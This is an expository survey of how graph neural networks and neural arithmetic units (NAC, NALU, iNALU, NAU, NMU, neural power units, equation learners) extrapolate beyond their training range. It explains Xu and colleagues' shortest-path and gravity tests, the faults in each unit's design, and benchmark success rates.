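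Most graph networks add the results instead, and with an MLP that computes d + w this gives 13 for T. The network then also has to learn the minimum, although no MLP receives the two candidates as separate inputs. One way is to use an exponential in one MLP and a logarithm in the next, since −(1/k)·log(e^(−6k) + e^(−7k)) is close to 6 for large k (5.999 for k = 5). An MLP can approximate both curves over the range of its training data, so a network with sum-aggregation may interpolate well. Outside that range a ReLU network becomes nearly linear and no longer approximates the minimum. Jegelka (2022), one of the researchers behind the hypothesis, gives this in her survey *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* as the reason why graph networks that extrapolate shortest paths use a different aggregation. She adds that an aligned network still needs varied training data to identify the correct linear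 function.

### Three tests

Xu and colleagues tested the hypothesis on three tasks, measuring the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average size of the error relative to the right answer. They present the results as charts without printed values, so it is clear which design did better, but not by exactly how much.

In the simplest task, the network has to find the largest degree in a graph, where a node's degree is the number of its neighbours. Xu and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 graphs with 20 to 30 nodes and tested them on graphs with 50 to 100. Networks that took the maximum over all nodes in their last step extrapolated better than networks that took the sum. The networks that took the maximum also handled irrelevant numbers attached to the nodes, even when those numbers were twice as large in the test as in training. This is the task for which Xu and colleagues proved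 correct extrapolation in the NTK regime, provided that the training graphs vary enough in their largest and smallest degrees and in the number of nodes that have them. Cycles fail this condition because every node has exactly two neighbours, and networks trained on cycles extrapolated worse.

Complete graphs, in which every node is a neighbour of every other, also fail the condition, because their largest and smallest degrees are always equal. For training on these graphs, the equations in the proof yield a network that returns the average of the two degrees, which is right for every complete graph but wrong for most others. Xu and colleagues nevertheless report that networks trained on complete graphs extrapolated well. They count this as a success of the theorem, but it looks more like the trained networks did better than the idealised network in the proof.

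For shortest paths, Xu and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and edge lengths between 1 and 5. The test graphs had 50 to 70 nodes, and in one version edge lengths up to 10. Networks with min-aggregation extrapolated better than networks with sum-aggregation. Their errors were still high when the training graphs had very few or very many edges, and lowest in between. The test covered larger graphs and longer edges, but Xu and colleagues chose source and target nodes whose shortest path had no more steps than the network's three rounds.

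Their third task was the motion of three bodies under gravity, one of them much heavier than the others. From the mass, position and velocity of each body, the network had to predict every velocity a moment later. For body u the answer is approximately

new velocity = old velocity + C·dt · (sum over the other bodies v of m_v(x_v − x_u)/|x_v − x_u|³),

where m is mass, x is position, C is a constant and dt is the length of the time step. A graph network that starts from masses and positions has to learn the division by the cube of the distance, and it extrapolated poorly. Xu and colleagues then computed m_v(x_v − x_u)/|x_v − x_u|³ for each pair of bodies in advance and attached it to the edge between them. This is a feature map, and it left the network with a linear function to learn. Extrapolation improved both for unseen masses, where they doubled the central mass from 100 to 200 kg, and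 for unseen distances.

All bodies were at least 30 metres apart in training, but between 1 and 20 metres apart in the distance test. The feature for a mass of 100 kg is 100/30² = 0.11 at 30 metres and 100 at 1 metre, so it can also exceed its training range by a factor of 900. This matters much less when the answer is a straight-line function of the feature.

### Did the designer supply the law?

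One could object that these networks extrapolate because someone who knew the law wrote it into them. Xu and colleagues reply that, in the gravity task, the new feature adds no information because it can be computed from the masses and positions the network already had. They also found that building in the right operation affects interpolation much less than extrapolation, which fits the view that it changes only what the network does outside its training data. On this account, the designer supplies the nonlinearity, and training still has to find the rest of the law.

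For gravity, a network given this feature only has to learn one constant and add the old velocity. The designer supplied most of the knowledge by choosing the exponent, and no other nonlinearity would have worked. If the designer had divided by the square of the distance instead of the cube, the feature would have size m/r, where r is the distance, and the true pull, m/r², would be a quadratic function of the feature. With m = 100 and all constants set to 1, a network that continued along the tangent from r = 30 would then predict a pull of 6.6 at r = 1 instead of 100.

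The reply is stronger for shortest paths. Designers of graph networks commonly choose among four ways of combining neighbours: sum, mean, maximum and minimum. That choice takes two bits, and none of the four was invented for shortest paths. The network then has to learn that the answer is the sum of the distance and the edge length, each with weight 1, and that the other inputs don't matter. Xu and colleagues accept the general point behind the objection, writing that successful extrapolation depends on task-specific nonlinearities and that finding these often requires expert knowledge or an extensive search through models.

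### Later work on alignment

In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) study how much training can find once the minimum is built into the network. Their analysis covers networks of any width and depth, not only infinitely wide ones, and adds a penalty for every nonzero weight. They prove that if a network with min-aggregation comes within a small amount ε of the lowest possible loss on certain small training graphs, its distances are accurate to within a factor of 1 ± Mε on every graph of any size, where M is the number of nodes that the source can reach in the training graphs.

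The proof counts the non-zero weights an L-layer network with m-layer MLPs needs to carry out K rounds of Bellman–Ford. The number is mL + mK + K, or ten for two layers, two-layer MLPs and two rounds. No network with fewer non-zero weights can fit the training graphs, so a network at the minimum has none to spare for anything else, and the training graphs force its weights to take values that reproduce the algorithm. A low training loss therefore guarantees that the network will extrapolate, which it does not for an ordinary MLP.

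The theorem does not show that gradient descent reaches the minimum, so Nerem and colleagues tested this. Gradient descent cannot reduce a count of weights directly, and they penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. After training on two rounds of Bellman–Ford, the network had an average relative error of 0.006 on 200 test graphs with up to 200 nodes. The same network trained without the penalty had an error of 0.288. They then tested both on sparse random graphs, first for the two rounds they had learned and then for six rounds, by applying each network three times in a row:

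| Average relative error | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, no penalty | 2.02% | 2.42% | 1.83% |
| Two rounds, penalty | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.35% |
| Six rounds, no penalty | 6.17% | 8.81% | 9.51% |
| Six rounds, penalty | 0.22% | 0.29% | 0.41% |

On these graphs even the network without the penalty was only about 2 per cent off after two rounds, so the built-in minimum seems to account for much of the accuracy. The penalty matters more when the network runs repeatedly, because small errors in one pass feed into the next. This is still a favourable setting, because Nerem and colleagues designed the training graphs for the purpose and the network already contained the minimum, the only operation Bellman–Ford needs besides addition.

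*MINAR* (2026) identifies the small set of weights, or circuit, that carries out Bellman–Ford in a network of the same kind. During training, this circuit began to generalise later than the full network did. The network may therefore do well on larger graphs before the circuit is accurate by itself.

Networks without a suitable built-in operation fare worse. *MINAR* and Nerem and colleagues both use min-aggregation, whereas *Mind The Gap* (2025) examines graph attention networks, which combine neighbours by a weighted average. The version of Bellman–Ford these networks learn is unfaithful, and the paper suggests this may be partly because they cannot keep track of the accumulated distance. It also tested networks with more direct access to edge lengths, but they did not generalise to longer problems, so the effect of the change was hard to judge.

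Other researchers have moved still more of the computation out of the trained parts. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) describes a 2025 design by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova in which each node is always in one of a set of discrete states, and the arithmetic on continuous numbers happens separately. The design achieved perfect results outside the training distribution on several graph algorithms. The discrete states probably explain part of the gain, because they can't accumulate small errors from round to round as continuous numbers can. However, the network learns even less of the arithmetic.

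Researchers have also applied alignment to harder problems. *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) aligns graph networks with primal-dual algorithms, which work on an optimisation problem and a companion version of it together. The tasks include NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast exact algorithm, and the networks generalised well to instances larger than those they were trained on.

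Most of this evidence comes from artificial graphs. *Learning Repetition-Invariant Representations for Polymer Informatics* (2025) criticises aligned models for being limited to synthetic benchmarks, although *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* cites several applications to real data. Transport networks are a natural application. The polymer paper aligns its own network with an algorithm for maximum spanning trees, which connect all the nodes of a graph without loops and with the greatest possible total edge weight. The network is trained on chains of repeated molecular units so that its description of a polymer does not depend on how many units the chain contains.

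## How do neural arithmetic units build the operation in?

In a graph network that takes a minimum, the designer fixes the nonlinear operation. An arithmetic unit is a trainable layer that can perform several operations, such as addition, multiplication and division, and its weights determine which one it applies to which inputs. With weights of −1, 0 or 1, the unit computes an exact sum, product or quotient for inputs of any size. Arithmetic units are a form of linear algorithmic alignment that leaves part of the choice of operation to training.

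### The neural accumulator

Trask and colleagues began with addition and subtraction. Their neural accumulator (NAC) is a layer of weighted sums, a = Wx, with no thresholds or activation function. A weight of 1 adds an input, −1 subtracts it and 0 ignores it, so with weights (1, −1, 0) and inputs (7, 2, 40) the output is 5. No weight can exceed 1 in size, so the layer cannot scale an input up.

If the weights could only be −1, 0 or 1, gradient descent would have no small steps to take. Trask and colleagues therefore compute each weight from two unrestricted numbers, W′ and M′:

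W = tanh(W′) · sigmoid(M′), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The tanh factor sets the sign, and the sigmoid factor switches the input on or off. Both curves are flat at their ends, so W barely responds to changes in W′ or M′ when both are large (W near 1), when W′ is very negative and M′ is large (W near −1), or when M′ is very negative (W near 0). Trask and colleagues call −1, 0 and 1 the stable points of the formula and expect W to tend towards them during training.

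A flat region holds a weight that arrives there, but it doesn't move other weights toward it. If the training error is lowest at W = 0.6, the gradient vanishes at 0.6 and the weight stays there. *Neural Arithmetic Units* (Madsen and Johansen, 2020) found experimentally that the formula does not create the intended bias towards −1, 0 and 1. Flatness also slows a weight's final approach to these values. For example, W reaches 0.99 at W′ = 3 and M′ = 5.3, and 0.999 at about W′ = 4.15 and M′ = 7.6, but no finite values give exactly 1.

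### The neural arithmetic logic unit

The neural arithmetic logic unit (NALU) adds a second path for products. Adding logarithms multiplies numbers: ln 3 + ln 5 = 2.708, and e^2.708 = 15. The product path applies the NAC's weighted sum to the logarithms of the inputs and exponentiates the result:

m = exp(W · log(|x| + ε)).

For two positive inputs, and ignoring the small constant ε that prevents taking the logarithm of zero, this equals x₁^W₁ · x₂^W₂. A weight of 1 multiplies by an input, −1 divides by it, 0.5 multiplies by its square root and 0 leaves it out. *Extrapolation and learning equations* (Martius and Lampert, 2016) traces the idea of multiplying inputs raised to trainable powers to the "product units" of Durbin and Rumelhart (1989).

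A gate g, a number between 0 and 1 that also comes from trainable weights G, mixes the sum path a and the product path m:

g = sigmoid(Gx), y = g·a + (1 − g)·m.

The unit adds and subtracts when g = 1, and multiplies and divides when g = 0. Both paths use the same W, so a weight of −1 subtracts an input on the additive path and divides by it on the multiplicative path. Each NALU output can therefore compute a sum or a product but not a combination such as x₁ + x₂·x₃, which takes two NALUs in sequence.

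### Why nearly right weights are not enough

Suppose training brings both weights to 0.99 instead of 1. The product path then returns (x₁x₂)^0.99, which is the right answer multiplied by (x₁x₂)^(−0.01), so the relative error grows with the size of the product. For 3 × 5 it returns 14.6, 2.7 per cent too low. For 300 × 500 it returns about 133,150 instead of 150,000, 11.2 per cent too low. To stay within 1 per cent at 300 × 500, both weights would have to be about 0.9992 or closer to 1.

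The sum path is less sensitive to inexact weights. With weights of 0.99, it returns 792 for 300 + 500, and its error is 1 per cent whatever the size of the inputs.

A gate that doesn't fully shut off the unused path causes a similar error. A NALU that should add, with exact weights and a gate of 0.999, returns 0.999 × 8 + 0.001 × 15 = 8.007 for 3 and 5. Training could easily leave an error this small uncorrected. For 300 and 500, the product path contributes 0.001 × 150,000 = 150, and the output is about 949 instead of 800.

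### Faults in the design

The product path takes the absolute values of its inputs, so it loses their signs. It returns 15 for −3 × 5, and no weights can make it return −15, because an exponential is never negative.

Inputs near zero make the NALU's multiplication unstable. If an irrelevant input is 0, ε is 10⁻⁷ and training has not yet moved the input's weight to 0, a weight of −0.5 multiplies the whole result by about 3,160, and a weight of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.0003. Madsen and Johansen show that the instability persists with an ε as large as 0.1 and weights only slightly below zero. They conclude that a unit that can divide is harder to train even for multiplication, because the steep regions caused by division remain in its error surface.

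*iNALU* (Schlör, Ring and Hotho, 2020) describes further faults, including that the gate depends on the inputs, although the right operation usually doesn't. Since sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z), reversing the signs of all inputs turns a gate of 0.98 into one of 0.02. A NALU that correctly computes 2 + 2 = 4 on its sum path would switch to its product path for −2 and −2, and return 4 instead of −4.

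While the gate is partly open to both paths, their errors can push the shared weights in opposite directions. For −2 × −3 = 6, the product path needs weights of 1, but those weights make the sum path return −5. The sum path can only come close to 6 with weights of −1, which make the product path return 1/6.

Schlör and colleagues also argue that when the sum and product paths share weights, a tiny negative weight on an irrelevant input, such as −0.00001, can make the product path's output very large while the sum path is correct. But a weight that small has almost no effect. If the input is 0 and an ε of 10⁻⁷ is added to it, raising the result to the power −0.00001 gives only 1.00016. The weight would have to be much further from zero, as it may well be early in training.

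Stacked multiplication units can overflow at the start of training. If every unit in a layer multiplies four inputs of about the same size x, the first layer returns x⁴, the second x¹⁶ and the third x⁶⁴. For x = 10, the third layer's output is about 10⁶⁴, which exceeds 3.4 × 10³⁸, the largest number the usual 32-bit format can hold.

### The improved NALU

The improved NALU, or iNALU, keeps the two paths and repairs the faults one at a time. Each path gets its own weights, and the gate becomes g = sigmoid(G), with one trainable number per output and no dependence on the inputs. To stop the overflow, Schlör and colleagues cap the exponent of the product path at 20:

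m = exp(min(W · log(max(|x|, ε)), 20)).

The cap also limits extrapolation. Since e²⁰ is about 485 million, the product path cannot return 30,000 × 30,000 = 900 million, even with perfect weights.

A separate factor restores the sign. It is the product, over all inputs, of sign(x)·|W| + 1 − |W|. A negative input with weight 1 or −1 contributes −1, and an input with weight 0 contributes 1 whatever its sign. But a negative input with weight 0.5 contributes −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, which makes the whole product 0, so the factor works only if the weights converge to −1, 0 or 1.

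To push the weights to −1, 0 or 1, which the NALU's formula alone does not do, Schlör and colleagues add a penalty of max(20 − |w|, 0)/20 for each raw parameter w, such as W′, M′ and G. The penalty is largest at w = 0 and vanishes at −20 and 20, where tanh and sigmoid are within about two billionths of their limits. They apply it only after the training error has fallen below a threshold, because it could otherwise interfere with the fit. If training stalls, the iNALU restarts from new random weights. Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021), in *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, point out that restarts are practical for a unit on its own but can take too much computation when it is part of a larger network.

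Their survey also covers the Golden Ratio NALU, which replaces e in tanh and sigmoid with 1.618 to smooth the gradients. This is equivalent to multiplying every W′ and M′ by ln 1.618 ≈ 0.48. The unit can represent exactly the same functions as the original NALU, so any benefit has to come from the different pace of training.

### Separate units for sums and products

Madsen and Johansen simplified the NAC instead of adding parts to it. Their neural addition unit (NAU) computes the same weighted sum, but with ordinary weights that are clipped to the range from −1 to 1 after every training step. They had found a problem with the tanh–sigmoid formula at the start of training. For the layer to be equally likely to add and subtract, tanh(W′) has to average zero over the random starting values. The gradient for M′ contains tanh(W′) as a factor, so it also averages zero. The gradient for a clipped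 weight has no such factor, and the weight can reach exactly 1.

A penalty added to the training error drives the weights to whole numbers. It is the average over all weights of

min(|W|, 1 − |W|),

multiplied by a strength λ. The penalty is 0 at −1, 0 and 1 and highest, at 0.5, halfway between them. It pushes a weight of 0.99 towards 1 just as hard as a weight of 0.6, whereas the push from a squared error fades as the fit improves. λ is zero early in training and then rises steadily to its full value. With a strong penalty from the first step, a weight on its way from 0.2 to 1 could be pushed back to 0.

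For products, Madsen and Johansen dropped the logarithm. Their neural multiplication unit (NMU) computes

z = (W₁x₁ + 1 − W₁) · (W₂x₂ + 1 − W₂) · … , with every weight between 0 and 1.

The factor is x when W = 1 and 1 when W = 0, which leaves the product unchanged. The unit doesn't discard the sign of x or become infinite when x is near zero. Madsen and Johansen deliberately left out division.

Suppose an NMU should multiply the first two of the inputs (−3, 5, 40) and ignore the third, so that the right answer is −15. Partway through training its weights are (0.9, 0.8, 0.1). The factors are then

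- 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 = −2.6,
- 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 = 4.2,
- 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 = 4.9,

and their product is −53.5. The output changes with each weight at a rate of (x − 1) times the other two factors, which gives −82.3, −51.0 and −425.9. The output is too negative, so a step of gradient descent lowers all three weights, the third by more than five times as much as the first. If the third weight reached 0 with the other two unchanged, the output would be −10.9. That is not negative enough, so further steps would raise the first two weights towards 1. At (1, 1, 0) the factors are −3, 5 and 1, and the answer is exact.

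The NMU responds differently from the NALU's product path when its weights are slightly wrong:

| | Product path of the NALU | NMU |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 5 with weights of 0.99 | 14.60 (2.7% off) | 14.78 (1.5% off) |
| 300 × 500 with weights of 0.99 | 133,150 (11.2% off) | 147,023 (2.0% off) |
| Effect of an irrelevant input of 4,000 with weight 0.01 | multiplies the answer by 1.09 | multiplies the answer by 40.99 |

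With two weights of 0.99, the NMU's error levels off at 1.99 per cent as positive inputs grow. An irrelevant input whose weight is not quite zero does far more harm in the NMU than in the NALU, because its factor grows linearly with the input. The NMU therefore depends heavily on the penalty to bring small weights to 0.

Madsen and Johansen also abandoned the gate, which in their experiments settled on one path almost at random, and stacked the units instead. To compute (x₁ + x₂)·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄), a NAU forms the two sums and an NMU multiplies them. For the inputs 1, 1.2, 1.8 and 2, this gives 2.2 × 6 = 13.2. The same stack can return a plain sum if the NMU passes one of its inputs through. But x₁·x₂ + x₃ needs the multiplication before the addition, so the designer now has to choose the order of the operations. *Improving the Robustness of Neural Multiplication Units with Reversible Stochasticity*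 (2022) describes a later variant that injects random noise the unit can reverse exactly, so that training can escape poor solutions without losing the exact one.

### Exponents that can take any value

In *Neural Power Units*, Heim, Pevný and Šmídl (2020) returned to logarithms in order to get division back. They recover the sign with complex numbers. Since e^(iπ) = −1, the complex logarithm of −3 is ln 3 + iπ. In a product of powers, every negative input thus adds π times its weight to an angle, and the cosine of the total angle supplies the sign. Their simpler unit, the RealNPU, computes

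y = exp(W₁ ln r₁ + W₂ ln r₂ + …) · cos(π(W₁k₁ + W₂k₂ + …)).

If the unit uses an input in full, r is its absolute value (plus a tiny ε), and k is 1 for a negative input and 0 otherwise. For −3 × 5, the exponential gives 15 and the cosine of π gives −1. For −8 ÷ 2, with weights 1 and −1, the exponential gives 4 and the cosine gives −1. For two negative inputs, each with weight 1, the cosine of 2π gives 1.

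Heim and colleagues found that the bare formula often trains badly when an irrelevant input is always close to zero. If its weight is near 1, it makes the whole product nearly zero whatever the other weights are, and the gradient no longer contains any information about them. They therefore gave each input a relevance gate g between 0 and 1, with

r = g·(|x| + ε) + 1 − g, and k = g for negative inputs.

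When the gate g is 0, the input becomes 1 and affects neither the size nor the sign of the result. All gates start at 0.5.

The full neural power unit (NPU) also gives each weight an imaginary part U:

y = exp(W·ln r − πU·k) · cos(U·ln r + πW·k).

For ordinary multiplication and division, U should end at zero. Heim and colleagues suggest that U helps training because its extra parameters provide a way around flat regions of the error surface, but it makes the finished unit harder to interpret.

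The weights of the NPU and RealNPU are exponents that can take any real value, so W = 0.5 gives a square root. The square root of a negative input is imaginary, and the RealNPU keeps only the real part, so its cosine factor is cos(π/2) = 0. A penalty that drives weights to whole numbers would rule out 0.5, so Heim and colleagues penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. This penalty pulls a correct exponent of 1 towards zero as strongly as a useless exponent of 0.1, and it doesn't favour 1 over 0.99. The product path's growing error can therefore return. When Heim and colleagues fitted a RealNPU to a simulated epidemic, the learned exponents were 0.57 and 0.62, while the simulation used 0.5 for both.

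Division remains the hardest of the four operations to learn. *Learning Division with Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (Mistry, Farrahi and Hare, 2021) modified the RealNPU and proposed two new units, the neural reciprocal unit and the neural multiplicative reciprocal unit, but reported that learning to divide two numbers robustly was still a challenge.

### Equation learners

Before the NALU, Martius and Lampert built the equation learner (EQL), a network in which each unit's operation is fixed. Each layer first computes weighted sums, z = Wy + b, as an MLP does, and passes them to its units. Some units return their input unchanged, some take its sine, cosine or sigmoid, and product units multiply two of the sums. Training only adjusts what each unit receives. Because the product units multiply exactly, negative inputs and values near zero cause no trouble.

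Each layer of product units can at most double the degree of a polynomial, so the number of layers limits how complicated a formula can become. Martius and Lampert preferred these units to the product units of 1989, which multiply all their inputs at once and tend to behave like high-degree polynomials. They left out roots and logarithms because these are defined only for positive inputs. *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (2018) later extended the network with division.

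The EQL has the same timing problem as the NAU, and Martius and Lampert solved it with three training phases. They apply no penalty for the first quarter of the steps, so the weights can move freely. From then until 95 per cent of the steps are done, they penalise the weights' absolute values to remove unnecessary connections. For the last 5 per cent, they fix every weight within 0.001 of zero at exactly zero and drop the penalty, which would otherwise leave the remaining weights too small.

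Martius and Lampert also had to choose among networks with different settings. A network that has learned the wrong formula can still do well on held-out data from the training range, because that test only requires good interpolation. For example, cos x and the polynomial 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24 are almost equal near zero, giving 0.540 and 0.542 at x = 1, but they give 0.28 and 14.5 at x = 5. Martius and Lampert therefore ranked the networks by held-out error and by the number of active hidden units, a rough measure of description length, and picked the one that did best on the two rankings combined. This method only helps if the network contains the right building blocks.

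### Designs from 2025 and 2026

The Domain Mixed Unit, which Curry (2025), in *The Domain Mixed Unit*, introduced, keeps the NALU's two paths but leaves much less to training. It takes two inputs. A selector fixed in advance at (1, 1) or (1, −1) determines whether the unit adds or subtracts, and the unit does so both on the numbers themselves and on their logarithms. Training sets only two gate values, G₁ and G₂, which mix the two results. With the selector (1, 1), the unit has to choose between a sum S and a product P, and the size of its output is

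|S|^G₁ · |P|^G₂.

The unit mixes the two paths on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the error from a small contribution by the wrong path. For 300 + 500, with gates of 0.999 for the sum and 0.001 for the product, the result is 804, compared with 949 from the NALU's gate. The sign is calculated separately, using a steep tanh of the sum for the linear path and the cosine of π times the number of negative inputs for the logarithmic path.

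In Curry's printed formulas, the linear path adds absolute values, which would give 8 for −3 + 5. He reports perfect scores on a range that contains numbers of both signs, so his program presumably adds the signed numbers. He also found that the unit trains much less reliably when the selector is trainable too. So the designer chooses between addition and subtraction, and training chooses between the two remaining operations.

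*IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) introduces a module that emulates a calculator inside a language model. The model can calculate without calling an external tool or writing intermediate text.

Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, proposed a way to avoid choosing a list of operations at all. He showed that one operation,

eml(x, y) = e^x − ln y,

together with the constant 1, is enough to build the functions of a scientific calculator. For example, e^x is eml(x, 1), and ln x is eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1)). The innermost step of the second formula gives e − ln x, the next gives e^e/x, and the outer one gives e − (e − ln x) = ln x. Every formula becomes a tree of identical nodes, and gradient descent can train such a tree.

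The drawback of EML trees is that they must be deep to express even simple formulas. According to *EML Trees Are Universal Approximators* (2026), trees with adjustable numbers in their nodes need three nodes on two levels to add two positive numbers, and six nodes on four levels to multiply them. Odrzywołek recovered exact formulas from data with trees of up to four levels. The construction in the 2026 paper takes six levels for x·y + z, so if his trees need similar depths, that formula is beyond what he tested. *Diversity of EML-type operators* (2026) describes both the depth and the recovery rates of his first attempt as very limited.

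## Do arithmetic units find the right operation when trained?

A NALU can represent exact multiplication, but training may not find the right weights, because gradient descent starts from random values and learns from examples in a limited range.

### The first results

Trask and colleagues gave their networks 100 random numbers at a time. The numbers in two sections of the list added up to a and b, and the positions of these sections were the same in every example. The network had to output a + b, a × b, a ÷ b or another simple function of the two, so it had to learn both which numbers mattered and which operation to apply. One set of test examples stayed within the training range. In every example of the other set, at least one of a, b and the answer was larger than any value in training.

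They divided each network's mean squared error by that of an untrained network with random weights and multiplied by 100. A score of 0 is perfect, and 100 is no better than no training. Outside the training range, the scores in 2018 were:

| Network | a + b | a × b | a ÷ b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU6 | 42.6 | 10.1 | 37.2 |
| Weighted sums only | 0.0 | 29.5 | 52.3 |
| NAC | 0.0 | 33.3 | 61.3 |
| NALU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

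ReLU6 is a ReLU whose output stops growing at 6, so a ReLU6 network levels off like a tanh network. Trask and colleagues used it as their baseline because it had the best median score on held-out data. According to their appendix, an ordinary ReLU network also scored 0.0 on addition and 5.0 on multiplication. The NALU's advantage was therefore on products, where every other network failed.

The scores are hard to interpret because they are relative to the untrained network's error, which changes from one test to the next. On division, the NALU's mean squared error rose from 0.06 inside the training range to 0.29 outside it, but its score improved from 5.3 to 0.7 because the untrained network's error rose much more, from 1.2 to 41.6.

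A model can also score 0.0 without giving exact answers. In a second version of the task, the network received the numbers over a series of steps, 10 in training and 1,000 in the test. On products, the NALU's error grew from 0.000003 in training to 47 in the test. That still rounds to a score of 0.0 because scores are relative to the untrained network's error, which was about 337,000. On division, the NALU scored above 999, meaning its error was more than ten times the untrained network's. Trask and colleagues explain that their units can produce extremely small numbers, and dividing by one of these greatly amplifies small errors.

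They also trained networks to count how often each digit appeared in a sequence of ten images of handwritten digits, then tested them on sequences of 1,000 images. The mean absolute error was 198.5 for an LSTM, 4.18 for a network with a NALU and 3.32 for one with a NAC. Each digit appears about 100 times in such a sequence, so the NAC was off by about 3 per cent, while the LSTM did worse than a network that always answered 0. When the task was to add up the digits, the NAC's error was 57.3 and the NALU's was 248.9, on totals of around 4,500. The NALU contains everything the NAC does, so its extra operations made it worse at a task that needs only addition.

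### A pass mark

Madsen and Johansen replaced these scores with a pass/fail threshold, first in a short 2019 paper and then in the 2020 paper that introduced the NAU and the NMU. They take the exact solution, change every weight in its first layer by 0.00001, and compute the resulting network's error outside the training range. A run counts as solved if its error there is smaller.

In their version of the 100-number task, a and b are sums of 25 numbers each. The test numbers average 4, so a and b are each about 100 and their product is about 10,000. Changing each weight by 0.00001 changes each sum by about 0.002 and the product by about 0.4. A network therefore passes only if its typical error is below about 0.4 on a product of about 10,000.

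They trained each type of network 100 times on numbers between 1 and 2, with different random starting weights and data each time, and tested it on numbers between 2 and 6. Each run could take up to five million steps. These are the shares of runs that passed:

| Network (two layers) | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums only | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| NALU | 14% | 14% | 0% |
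| NAC, with the NALU's product path for multiplication | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| NAU, with the NMU for multiplication | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The NALU's error score was 0.0 on both addition and multiplication in 2018, but here it passed in 14 runs on addition and in none on multiplication. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Trask and colleagues did not describe their training set-up in detail, and a score of 0.0 on their scale could include errors too large to pass this test.

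The result for weighted sums is more surprising. Two weighted-sum layers can represent a − b exactly, because subtraction is itself a weighted sum, but only 7 of 100 runs ended with accurate enough weights.

Madsen and Johansen also recorded the step at which each successful run first passed. On multiplication, the median was 1.4 million steps for the NMU and 2.8 million for the product path. The product path was unreliable even on a small problem, (x₁ + x₂)·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄), which has four inputs and requires ten correct weights. It passed in 13 per cent of runs, compared with 26 per cent for the NALU and 94 per cent for the NMU.

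### Why gates and division are hard to train

Madsen and Johansen observed that both paths of the NALU first move towards a solution, and then the gate selects one almost at random. If the gate closes the path required for the task, almost no gradient reaches that path, so training cannot correct the mistake.

To isolate the gate, one experiment used a NAC for the first layer and a NALU only for the second. With shared weights, this network passed in 34 per cent of runs on addition and 24 per cent on multiplication. With separate weights for each path, it passed in 51 per cent on addition and 22 per cent on multiplication. The improvement on addition apparently arose only because the gate settled on the sum path more often, regardless of the task.

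Using better units for the addition and multiplication paths did not solve the problem either. A gate between a NAU and an NMU succeeded in 37 per cent of runs on addition and 62 per cent on multiplication, although each unit alone is close to perfect at its own task. The problem grows quickly with the number of outputs. If each gate has an independent 50 per cent chance of being right, ten gates are all right in about one run in a thousand.

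None of the networks passed on division in any of their 100 runs, including the NALU and its product path, which can represent division exactly. The product path's instability near zero can arise even if all the training numbers are between 1 and 2. The usual starting weights average zero, so the sums the first layer passes on tend to start near zero.

Madsen and Johansen also measured how much the ability to divide hinders multiplication. When they restricted the weights of the product path to between 0 and 1, which rules out division, and left the task otherwise unchanged, its success rate on multiplication rose from 31 to 100 per cent. The improvement disappeared when they added many more hidden units, most of them superfluous. They attribute this to the logarithms and exponentials in the product path, whose average output at the start is above 1 and grows with the number of inputs, whatever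 the starting weights. The NMU coped with many more hidden units when trained with the penalty that pushes its weights to 0 or 1, but without it failed as soon as the hidden layer grew.

### Nine training ranges

Mistry and colleagues found that other researchers' tests of their units, on what looked like the same task, had set-ups too different to compare. Madsen and Johansen trained 100 networks for five million steps each. Heim and colleagues trained ten for 50,000 steps, with 100 hidden units instead of two, and replaced a ÷ b with 1 ÷ a. Schlör and colleagues trained ten for 100,000 steps, on sections of the list that did not overlap. Schlör and colleagues reported that their iNALU was far better than the NALU, whereas Heim and colleagues found only a minor improvement.

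Mistry and colleagues therefore designed a simpler common benchmark. A single unit receives two numbers and has to add, subtract, multiply or divide them, so there are no irrelevant inputs and there is no second layer. They trained each unit on nine ranges of numbers, 25 times per range and for 50,000 steps, and used the same kind of pass mark. Curry lists the success rates for each range. The table gives their averages over the nine ranges, with the number of ranges on which all 25 runs passed in brackets:

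| Unit | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NALU | 46% (0) | 14% (0) | 24% (0) | 0% (0) |
| iNALU | 100% (9) | 88% (7) | 66% (5) | 36% (3) |
| NAU | 100% (9) | 100% (9) | – | – |
| NMU | – | – | 94% (7) | – |
| RealNPU | – | – | 26% (1) | 38% (1) |

Averaged over ranges of numbers, the units that specialise in one or two operations do best at them, and no unit divides reliably. But success varies widely between ranges. The iNALU learned to multiply in every run on numbers from 1 to 2, but in only 4 per cent of runs on numbers from 0.1 to 0.2. The RealNPU learned to divide in every run on numbers from 1 to 2, but in 16 per cent of runs on numbers from 1.1 to 1.2, even though the second range lies within the first.

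When the training inputs span a narrow range, a wrong formula can fit the data almost as well as the right one. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between 1.1 and 1.2, their product differs from 1.15·(x₁ + x₂) − 1.3225 by at most 0.0025, though this formula never multiplies x₁ by x₂. At x₁ = x₂ = 6, it gives about 12.5 instead of 36. A network that is still far from multiplying can therefore have a very small training error, which produces only small corrections to the weights. This can't be the whole explanation, because the iNALU learned multiplication in every run on this narrow range.

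Only the NAU, on addition and subtraction, and the iNALU, on addition, passed in all runs on all nine ranges. Mistry and colleagues then gave these units irrelevant inputs. With eight irrelevant inputs alongside the two relevant ones, the iNALU failed at addition on several ranges, and the NAU failed at addition on two, 1.1 to 1.2 and −1.2 to −1.1. With 98 irrelevant inputs, the NAU also failed at subtraction on those two ranges. Any two numbers between 1.1 and 1.2 add up to between 2.2 and 2.4, so adding the wrong pair causes little error on the training data. Madsen and Johansen's NAU had passed every time with 100 inputs, but on the wider range from 1 to 2.

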